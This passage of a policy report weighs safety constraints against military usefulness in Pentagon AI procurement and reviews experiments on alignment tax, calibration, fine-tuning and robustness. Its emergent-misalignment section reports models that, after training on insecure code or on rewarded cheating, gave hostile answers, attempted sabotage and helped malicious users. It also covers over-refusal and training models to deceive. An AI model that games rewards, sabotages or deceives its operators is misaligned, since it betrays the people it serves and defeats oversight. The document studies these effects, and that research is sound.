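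Specialists in procurement law object mainly to missing safeguards. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo creates a power to waive requirements without mentioning any controls to compensate for the waivers. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that "any lawful use" moves the work of managing risk from the supplier to the government, and notes that retirements and buyouts are shrinking the staff who would have to do that work. Hegseth may still be right that slowness is the greater danger, but these gaps make the danger of moving fast larger than it had to be.

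In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, which is close to what an engineer would need to align it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the directive as a retreat from the earlier hands-off approach. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a policy that requires both speed and safeguards (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, are more critical, noting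 that the directive orders standard testing methods but names no office to do the assurance work and directs no money to it.

### What each constraint takes away

#### Lost ability

Armed forces have long traded some performance for toughness. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, observes that equipment built to military specifications is often tougher than its commercial equivalent but bulkier, heavier or harder to use. Training that makes a language model safer could similarly weaken its unrelated skills, and experiments can measure any such loss.

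The memo's complaint about "tuning" is also about ability, since a model trained to shade its answers would make a poor intelligence analyst. But such a model would also be misaligned with its military operator, because it would be serving someone else's purpose, so removing the tuning would make it both more useful and more aligned in that narrow sense. The memo gives no example of tuning that spoiled a military task, so the size of this loss in performance is unknown. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes Pentagon guidance of 20 October 2026 that gives buyers sample contract language and lists of documents to demand from suppliers. A reseller may know much less than the developer about how a model was trained, and the guidance allows for differences in the information available.

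#### Refused tasks

When a model refuses a request, the force loses whatever the answer would have been worth at that moment. Refusals also make planning harder, because a staff that cannot predict them has to keep another way of doing the job. Hegseth said in the SpaceX speech that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Researchers have measured how often models refuse military requests, and their results are better evidence than the speech of how much refusals hinder the force.

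A military doesn't have to accept the AI refusals that suit the public. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, foresees tension between "any lawful use" and ordinary commercial guardrails, and suggests that companies may have to consider separate products for different markets. A military version could answer questions about explosives while the public version still refused. Building and maintaining two versions would cost money, but the military would lose little performance.

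#### Delay

The complaint about delay has the strongest quantitative evidence. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a single authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported less than six months. Developers release new models every few months, so a model submitted for authorisation on the day of its release may be several versions out of date by the time it is approved.

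Most of that wait has little to do with whether the AI gives good answers. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security accreditation, which checks whether a program endangers the network that hosts it, from capability evaluation, which checks whether the program does what the supplier claims and how it fails. They would speed up accreditation by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the system continuously, but keep independent evaluation as a condition of use. If that works, the Pentagon can recover many of the lost months without fielding unevaluated models.

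Evaluation is slow partly because few people are left to do it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Waiving rules has not produced the promised speed. The strategy's showcase projects were due to give first demonstrations in July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the date. They blame shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, which a board cannot fix by waiving rules.

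The F-35 fighter shows that a programme can be slow without being careful. Scharre writes that it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice". It still took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment.

#### Control by a supplier

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objecting to leaving the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to its models. This worry is reasonable whatever one thinks of Anthropic's particular limits, because an officer planning an operation needs to know that the software won't stop working halfway through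 it.

Nguyen distinguishes who controls a system once it is in service from what the government may lawfully do with it, two questions that were conflated in the quarrel with Anthropic. NSPM-11 settles the question of control by requiring agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen thinks the authority to set limits on use belongs with Congress, a question the directive leaves unsettled.

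Toh and Mullins reply that the dependence comes from renting commercial technology. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the system, because thousands of its employees protested. A supplier that accepts every lawful use can still lose its staff's support, raise its prices or go bankrupt. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, especially its data systems, but concede that this would bring inefficiencies and upfront costs.

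More suppliers would also help, but switching is still slow. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight, and Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the companies agreed to "lawful operational use". After the break with Anthropic in February, the Pentagon fast-tracked its migration, but it was still unfinished in September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

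### Can a restriction ever improve the result?

A short piece of mathematics seems to settle the matter in favour of fewer constraints. Let X be the set of everything a system could do and V(x) the true value of doing x. A safety constraint removes some options and leaves a smaller set S. Whatever is best in S was also available in X, so

max V(x) over S ≤ max V(x) over X.

Restricting a set of options cannot improve the best one available, and it does no harm only if the best option remains. This reasoning does not depend on any facts about AI, so it applies equally to a refusal rule, a requirement for human approval and a contract clause.

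The argument that constraints reduce performance and flexibility also applies to the Pentagon's own rules. By refusing models whose suppliers limit their use, the department leaves itself fewer models to choose from. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. The department can answer that a model it might lose in mid-campaign is worth less than its test scores suggest. That answer is sensible, but it justifies a restriction by citing a danger that test scores don't measure, which is also how people who favour safety constraints justify them.

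The inequality compares the best options, and a system reaches the best option only if it chooses by true value. A trained model chooses by something else, such as a learned estimate of what its graders liked. Suppose option X has a score of 5 and a true value of 5, while option Y has a score of 8 and a true value of −10. The system picks the higher score, so the force ends up with −10. If someone bans Y, the system picks X and the true result rises to 5. The theorem still holds, because the best available true value is 5 with or without the ban. The ban can matter more for a more capable system, since a weaker one might never discover Y.

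This reply shows that a constraint can help, not that any given constraint does. If there is also an option Z with a score of 9 and a true value of 9, the unrestricted system picks it. A clumsy rule that bans both Y and Z reduces the result to 5, a loss of 4. Whoever writes the rule has to know something about where the score is misleading. A developer who has watched a model cheat on coding tests knows this about coding, but may know very little about which requests from a targeting cell are proper. A rule written without that knowledge could easily remove the good options.

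Organisations also pursue imperfect measures of success. Hegseth's memo orders measures of deployment speed, system usage and mission impact, and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and impact. Impact is hard to measure, while speed and usage are easy to count, so managers may be tempted to focus on those. According to government auditors whom Scharre cites, schedule pressure led the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called a vortex ring state, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. If a rule that nobody could waive had required all 103 tests, the programme could not have met the deadline by running only 33.

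The mathematics also assumes that an option is worth the same with or without the constraint. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust. If operators use a system only because it passed an independent test, the test has raised the value of everything the system does.

### Weighing errors against refusals

Whether a more cautious system is worth having depends on what errors and refusals cost. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers describe no real product. Let a be the share of requests that a system answers and p the share of its answers that are right. A right answer brings a gain G, an error brings a loss L, and a refusal costs c. The average value of a request is then

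a(pG − (1 − p)L) − (1 − a)c.

System A answers every request and is right 95 per cent of the time, so a = 1 and p = 0.95. System B answers 90 per cent of requests and gets 99.5 per cent of its answers right, so a = 0.9 and p = 0.995. With G set at 1, the formula gives 0.95 − 0.05L for A and 0.8955 − 0.0045L − 0.1c for B. If refusals do no harm beyond the missed gain (c = 0), B is better whenever L exceeds about 1.2, which is when an error does slightly more harm than a right answer does good. The last column of the table shows the result if the force has no system and every request goes unanswered.

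| Loss from an error (L) | Cost of a refusal (c) | System A | System B | No system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −10 |

When errors carry a large penalty and refusals carry none, A is worse than having no system, while B is well worth using. The order reverses when each refusal carries a penalty of 10, as it might for a ship's crew asking whether an approaching object is a missile. Both systems then show a small average loss, but either is far better than refusing every question. With an error penalty of L = 20, the two systems perform equally well when the refusal penalty c is about 8.6, so A, the bolder system, is the better choice only if a refusal is more than about 43% as bad as an error. Refusals in plenty of staff work fall well below that threshold because an analyst can usually look up the answer,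 but those in air defence may not.

System B's advantage comes from declining requests it would have answered wrongly. Out of 100 requests, A makes 5 errors and B makes fewer than half an error, so if both use the same underlying model, B's 10 refusals must include nearly all the requests that A gets wrong. A model that declines when its evidence is thin might manage this. A misuse safeguard that blocks requests by subject probably won't, because a question about killing somebody is no more likely than another to get a wrong answer. Suppose the refusals fall at random, so that p stays at 0.95, and let L be 5 and c be 0. The system that answers everything is then worth 0.70 per request, and the one that refuses a tenth is worth 0.63. The force loses a tenth of the value with no gain in accuracy. It may gain protection against a thief or a disloyal insider, but the formula omits this benefit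 because it assumes every request is legitimate.

The same arithmetic applies to delay. If a model is worth using for 12 months before something better replaces it, and three months of testing would turn system A into system B, then B has only nine months of service and must be worth at least a third more per request than A to justify the wait. With c at 0 and L at 5, A is worth 0.70 and B 0.87, so the force does better to field A at once. At L = 8, the values are 0.55 and 0.86, and the force does better to wait. These figures assume that nothing is in service during the three months. If last year's model is still running, the force loses only the difference in value between the old model and the new one while it waits, which weakens the case for a single 30-day rule across a department that already has models in use.

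If a supplier can withdraw a model, *a* could drop to 0 for every task on the same day. Where *c* is large, a force could reasonably spend a lot, or accept a somewhat worse model, to avoid that risk.

### A rival that skips the safety work

The argument also has a competitive form. If a rival skips safety work, it fields its systems sooner, and the careful side may lose a war before its better system arrives. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US National Defense University, Annett expects the speed and quality of decision-making to be decisive, and observes that this emphasis tends to give lower priority to alignment with multinational norms.

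The logic resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In another illustrative example, two rivals each decide whether to test their systems thoroughly. If both test, each gets 0. If only one skips the tests, it gains 3 from its lead and the other loses 3. If both skip, they suffer accidents and neither has a lead, so each gets −2. Skipping is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 3 is more than 0 and −2 is more than −3. Both sides therefore skip and get −2, when they could have had 0. Scharre calls this outcome a "race to the bottom" on safety.

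The dilemma depends on the assumption that the system fielded early works. Untested systems might instead fail so often in combat that a side that skips testing loses 1 against a rival that tests, and the rival gains 1. Testing would then be better whatever the rival does, since it yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival tests and 1 rather than −2 if the rival doesn't, and the dilemma would disappear. Which payoffs are more realistic depends on how often untested systems work in war, which a force that has skipped testing is badly placed to know.

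Some evidence supports the second set. Even the Patriot, a narrow system tested for decades, shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the language models the Pentagon now fields on 30-day timelines are neither mature nor narrow. They also contend that advantage depends more on how widely a military uses a capability than on who fields the most advanced version first, and that wide use requires trust. Scharre expects that systems that work as humans intend will be a strength in the long run, even if they need more testing at the start.

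But wars sometimes end before long-run benefits appear, and armed forces accept accidents that a civilian business would not. Accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. The Pentagon kept developing the Osprey through four crashes and 30 deaths because it wanted the aircraft's capabilities. If an enemy is already attacking, a drone that finds its target six times in ten may be worth far more than a better one next year. The race argument is therefore strongest for cheap weapons like the Lancet and weakest for agents with wide access to a command network.

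Competition also affects how much time people have to approve a machine's decisions once it is in use. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if rivals let machines decide alone and those machines acted faster, "even if they're bad". Human approval always adds seconds, which better testing cannot remove. Financial markets had a similar problem when trading programs began to act in milliseconds and prices sometimes collapsed within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Rival states have no regulator above them, so, as Scharre notes, they would have to create any equivalent themselves.

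## Experiments on what safety training does to general ability

Published experiments have tested the same model before and after safety training to measure the alignment tax, which is the general ability lost through that training. The results range from a loss of about half of a model's mathematics score to a gain. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers did the training.

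### Why ability can fall or rise

A language model uses the same weights to solve equations, translate French and decide whether to refuse, so an update made for one purpose can disrupt the others. For example, suppose a tiny model has two weights, 2 and 3, multiplies each by an input number and adds the results. An ordinary request is the input (1, 1), and the correct output is 5. A harmful request is the input (1, 0), which produces 2, but the developer wants 0, which stands for a refusal. The most direct correction is to cut the first weight from 2 to 0. The harmful request then produces 0, but ordinary requests produce 3 instead of 5. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting.

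Safety training can also raise ability, because a pretrained model continues text and often doesn't do what the user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. InstructGPT, the same model after training on human feedback, wrote the story, although very little of that training was in French. GPT-3 could presumably write French already, and the training made that ability available to users. On a strict definition, the model's capability may not have changed, but it became much more useful.

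### Early results

InstructGPT is also the best-known example of an alignment tax. Forty contractors provided the sample answers and the feedback. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, but its scores fell on several standard tests. To counter this, OpenAI mixed text from the original pretraining into the new training. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

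| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy recovered most of the loss, but it helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. The DROP score then fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. A simpler remedy, penalising the model for straying from its starting behaviour, never fully repaired the damage, even at 100 times the usual strength. Training the largest model on human feedback took little extra computation, less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3's pretraining had used.

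This loss of general ability came from training the model to do what users wanted and had little to do with safeguards against misuse. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of several sizes for harmlessness. Small models did much worse on general language tests afterwards. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and as well as before when it included examples. Larger models seem less prone to catastrophic forgetting, which probably explains part of the difference. The training also improved the programming of models that had already learned to code.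 Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest alignment measures did not reduce large models' performance.

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. When Bai and colleagues trained grading models mainly on one of these qualities, the models did much worse than chance at judging the other. The general language tests didn't reveal this conflict because they rarely include requests that a model might refuse.

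In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss of general ability during training in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. As its alignment score rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. They tried stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small add-on to the weights, and several other remedies. Each reduced forgetting but gave up some of the gain in alignment. Averaging the model's weights from before and after the training usually gave the best compromise. Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging on only one of three kinds of test.

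A refined version of the method, which averages different layers in different proportions, improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model with 7 billion parameters, on every measure Lin and colleagues reported. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent. They say that averaging reduces the tax without eliminating it.

### Refusal training and reasoning models

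The largest recent loss of general ability comes from an experiment on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three such models, each built from the same 32-billion-parameter model with different reasoning training. They fine-tuned each one for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses.

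Huang and colleagues compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model's example responses contain long reasoning about each request. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and safety as the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. These are the results for one of the three models, s1.1-32B.

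| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent. The training took ten minutes on eight processors. The model probably learned to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics, because it was trained 5,000 times on the same few words of reasoning.

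SafeChain reduced general ability less, but it also improved safety less. Its results varied widely between models. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on the science questions, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost 8 points with no gain in safety, as its harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less harm to ability when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

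Huang and colleagues tested too little to support their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They tried one training recipe and mixed no reasoning problems into it, although OpenAI had shown three years earlier how much a similar mixture could help. The paper that introduced SafeChain had also reported that it improved reasoning on some tests.

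Later researchers have looked for safety training methods that reduce general ability less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and trains the rest for refusal. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in safety examples can give a better trade-off between safety and ability, so brevity alone may not explain DirectRefusal's poor result. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, on examples neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

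### Null-space training

In the two-weight model, lowering the first weight to 0 and raising the second by the same amount is a better correction than only lowering the first, because it leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. Changing the weights from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5 gives 0 for the harmful request and still gives 5 for ordinary ones. Mathematicians call the set of changes that do not affect certain outputs a null space.

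Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this idea to language models and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their method, NSPO, works on each layer's weight matrix W as follows:

1. Run 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through the original model, and record the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix K.
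2. Compute KKᵀ, a much smaller matrix that shows how strongly ordinary tasks use each direction in the space of inputs.
3. Keep only the directions that ordinary tasks hardly use, with a strength (eigenvalue) of at most 0.0005, and build from them a matrix P that projects any change onto those directions.
4. At each step of safety training, compute the usual update G and replace it with GP.

Because PK is approximately zero, (W − ηGP)K is approximately WK, where η is the step size, so the layer's output for the recorded tasks barely changes. The projected update still improves safety, though more slowly, because projection can shorten an update or change its direction but cannot reverse it. In the two-weight model, the direct correction (−2, 0) becomes (−1, +1), which reduces the harmful output from 2 to 1 and leaves the ordinary output at 5. Further steps move the harmful output towards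 0.

The guarantee covers only work that resembles the recorded samples, and safety training can change the model only in directions those samples don't use. If ordinary requests in the two-weight model also arrived as (0, 1), every change to either weight would alter some ordinary output, and projection would leave nothing to train. Large models have many more unused directions, but the same limit appears in Niu and colleagues' tests, where recording more samples protected ability better but made the safety training less effective.

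The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared NSPO with other methods. The table shows results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and the numbers show how often the model complied with them.

| Training method | HarmBench (%) | SORRY-Bench (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 13.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 |
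| SafeRLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 37.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR and NSPO made Qwen about equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halved its mathematics score and NSPO left it intact. The loss of at least half that score was therefore due to the method rather than to safety itself. On the other six tests of ability, Qwen lost no more than 0.1 points with NSPO. Llama3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model, lost 2.9 points with NSPO on a test of following instructions and less than 1 point on everything else. Niu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully, but a difference in tuning is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap.

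Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four common methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and also found that results depend on the method. Not all the methods that did best on factual accuracy also did best on safety.

### Lost calibration

A model can keep its accuracy but become less trustworthy if its calibration worsens. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

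In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared pretrained models with the versions their developers released after alignment training. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-27B fell slightly, from 49.4 to 47.8 per cent, but its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. Calibration became much worse in all seven models. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 to over 90 per cent with no matching gain in accuracy.

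Overconfidence matters to an intelligence staff because it removes a warning that an answer may be wrong. A system can decline to answer on thin evidence only if it can detect that the evidence is thin. However, these measurements concern the model's internal probabilities, and a model can still express doubt in words.

Hu and colleagues then averaged each model's weights from before and after alignment training, a step that needs no further training. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. The first column gives the aligned version's share of the average, and the last gives a safety score on a toxic-language test, where higher is better.

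| Aligned share | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Following instructions (%) | Hard mathematics (%) | Toxicity safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

An even mixture of the old and new weights halved the calibration error and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original version. Hu and colleagues call such mixtures "sweet spots", but this one lost almost 30 points on following instructions and all of the improvement in toxicity. Even a 10 per cent share of the old weights removed most of that improvement. Averaging may suit a system that ranks possible explanations for an analyst to check, but it would be a poor choice for one that must carry out orders exactly.

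Alignment training also more than tripled this model's score on the hard mathematics test. The comparison can't show how much of any change came from safety training, because Hu and colleagues count everything developers do after pretraining as alignment.

### Small models and narrow measures

Recent public experiments have used fairly small models. Huang and colleagues' models have 32 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' largest has 27 billion, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Bai and colleagues found that larger models lost less ability, so experiments on small models may overstate the loss in large ones. But Bai's models did not reason at length, and long reasoning may be easier to damage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers models with up to 235 billion parameters and reports that training after pretraining can erode safety. However, it compares finished models,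 so it can't replace testing one model before and after training. Only the developers of the leading closed models have the earlier versions needed to test them this way.

In most of these experiments, "safety" means refusing harmful requests, or at least not answering them harmfully, so it is a safeguard against misuse. A method may teach a model to refuse such requests without making it worse at mathematics, yet do nothing to make it pursue its operator's goals. Training a model to resist attack can have separate drawbacks.

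The tests of ability are also narrow. They consist largely of school and university questions, programming problems and simple instructions, which a model has little reason to refuse. A model that had begun to refuse every question about explosives could still get full marks. The measured tax would then be zero, even though those refusals might be the training's biggest drawback for a military user.

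### What training for a task does to safety

A force that adapts a civilian model to its own work faces the reverse problem, since new skills can overwrite safety training. The reasoning training in Huang and colleagues' experiment had this effect, though it was meant to improve problem-solving. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour even when the new examples are harmless. They also found that small changes in procedure produced surprisingly different safety scores.

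Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested this more thoroughly for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of harmless examples, including school mathematics and science questions. After each pass through the examples, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests.

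Safety usually worsened during the first two passes and then recovered. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and the smallest model ended less safe. Qwen-4B gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of the requests at the start and to 8.5 per cent after training on school mathematics. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

Some of the worst safety scores were false. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-4B started to answer nearly everything with a single letter. The automated judge, a model called Llama Guard, marked many of those letters as unsafe. Qwen-4B was therefore scored as answering 49 per cent of unsafe requests harmfully, although it had lost general ability rather than safety.

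Conclusions also depended on the test. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests. Counting refusals gave different results from counting harmful answers, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with harmless general information. In the smallest model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions.

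Protecting a model's existing safety behaviour can also reduce how much it learns from new training. SafeLoRA, a method that restricts new updates to directions associated with safety, lowered Llama-8B's best accuracy on science questions from 74 to 70 per cent. With Qwen-4B and school mathematics, the same method raised accuracy from 73 to 79 per cent and reduced harmful answers. A buyer therefore can't assume from results on someone else's model that the method will raise or lower accuracy on their own.

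### Emergent misalignment

Losing refusals only makes a model easier to misuse, while some kinds of fine-tuning appear to come closer to giving it a harmful aim. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained instead to comply with harmful requests showed much less of this behaviour.

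The wider misbehaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the code. It did not appear when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, even though the answers were just as flawed. The original examples seem to have taught the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, and this behaviour carried over to other tasks.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice or risky financial advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

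MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking can have the same result. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was rewarded. It learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. Preventing the cheating would help performance as well as safety.

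### Retraining a civilian model for military work

A military customer may want to add knowledge of its own procedures, remove refusals, or teach skills such as deceiving an enemy or breaking into a network. Training on logistics manuals resembles the harmless fine-tuning that Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied, and could raise or lower safety scores. Removing refusals deliberately weakens a safeguard, so the force needs another way to stop a thief or a disloyal insider from misusing the model. Neither change is likely to make the model act against its operators.

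Training in deception or intrusion is more worrying, because the examples resemble those that caused emergent misalignment. These experiments give some support to CNAS's warning that a habit of deception could spread beyond authorised work, although none of them used military material. The computer-security class suggests that examples should be safer if they show who authorised an operation and have the model report honestly to its own side than if they show lying or flawed code without that context. Whether this holds for a large model under realistic military training is an open question.

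A military force can also use the protective methods to preserve the abilities it needs. With null-space training, the recorded samples determine which abilities survive, so the force could include intelligence summaries and supply plans as well as school mathematics. It would then need to test the retrained model on military tasks and on legitimate requests that sound dangerous. It would also need to test the model in work with tools, since MacDiarmid and colleagues could learn little from a model's good behaviour in conversation about how it would act as an agent. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a model that replies to everything with the letter B could otherwise be mistaken for a dangerous one.

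Projection and averaging both require access to a model's weights. Buyers of closed models usually don't have that access, so the Pentagon would have to get the developer to apply these methods, or use a model whose weights are public.

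## Experiments on robustness to attack and ordinary accuracy

A model that keeps its general ability after safety training can still fail when someone tampers with its input. Researchers have studied this longest in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as ship or truck. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and the classifier often assigns high confidence to its wrong answer.

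Ordinary tests measure average performance, which is a poor guide when an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose a classifier misses one truck in a hundred because of an unusual paint pattern. A civilian user will rarely notice, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. Researchers therefore report both standard accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. The attacker might be allowed, for example, to change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

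The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average error L(x, y; θ) over inputs x with correct labels y. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

max L(x + c, y; θ) over all changes c no larger than ε,

where ε is the size of the largest change allowed. In practice, the developer takes a batch of pictures, searches for the change to each that does the most harm, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, and repeats. The search usually takes ten steps. That makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

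### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Adversarial training also tends to reduce standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some data no method can avoid this. They invented a task in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
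- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

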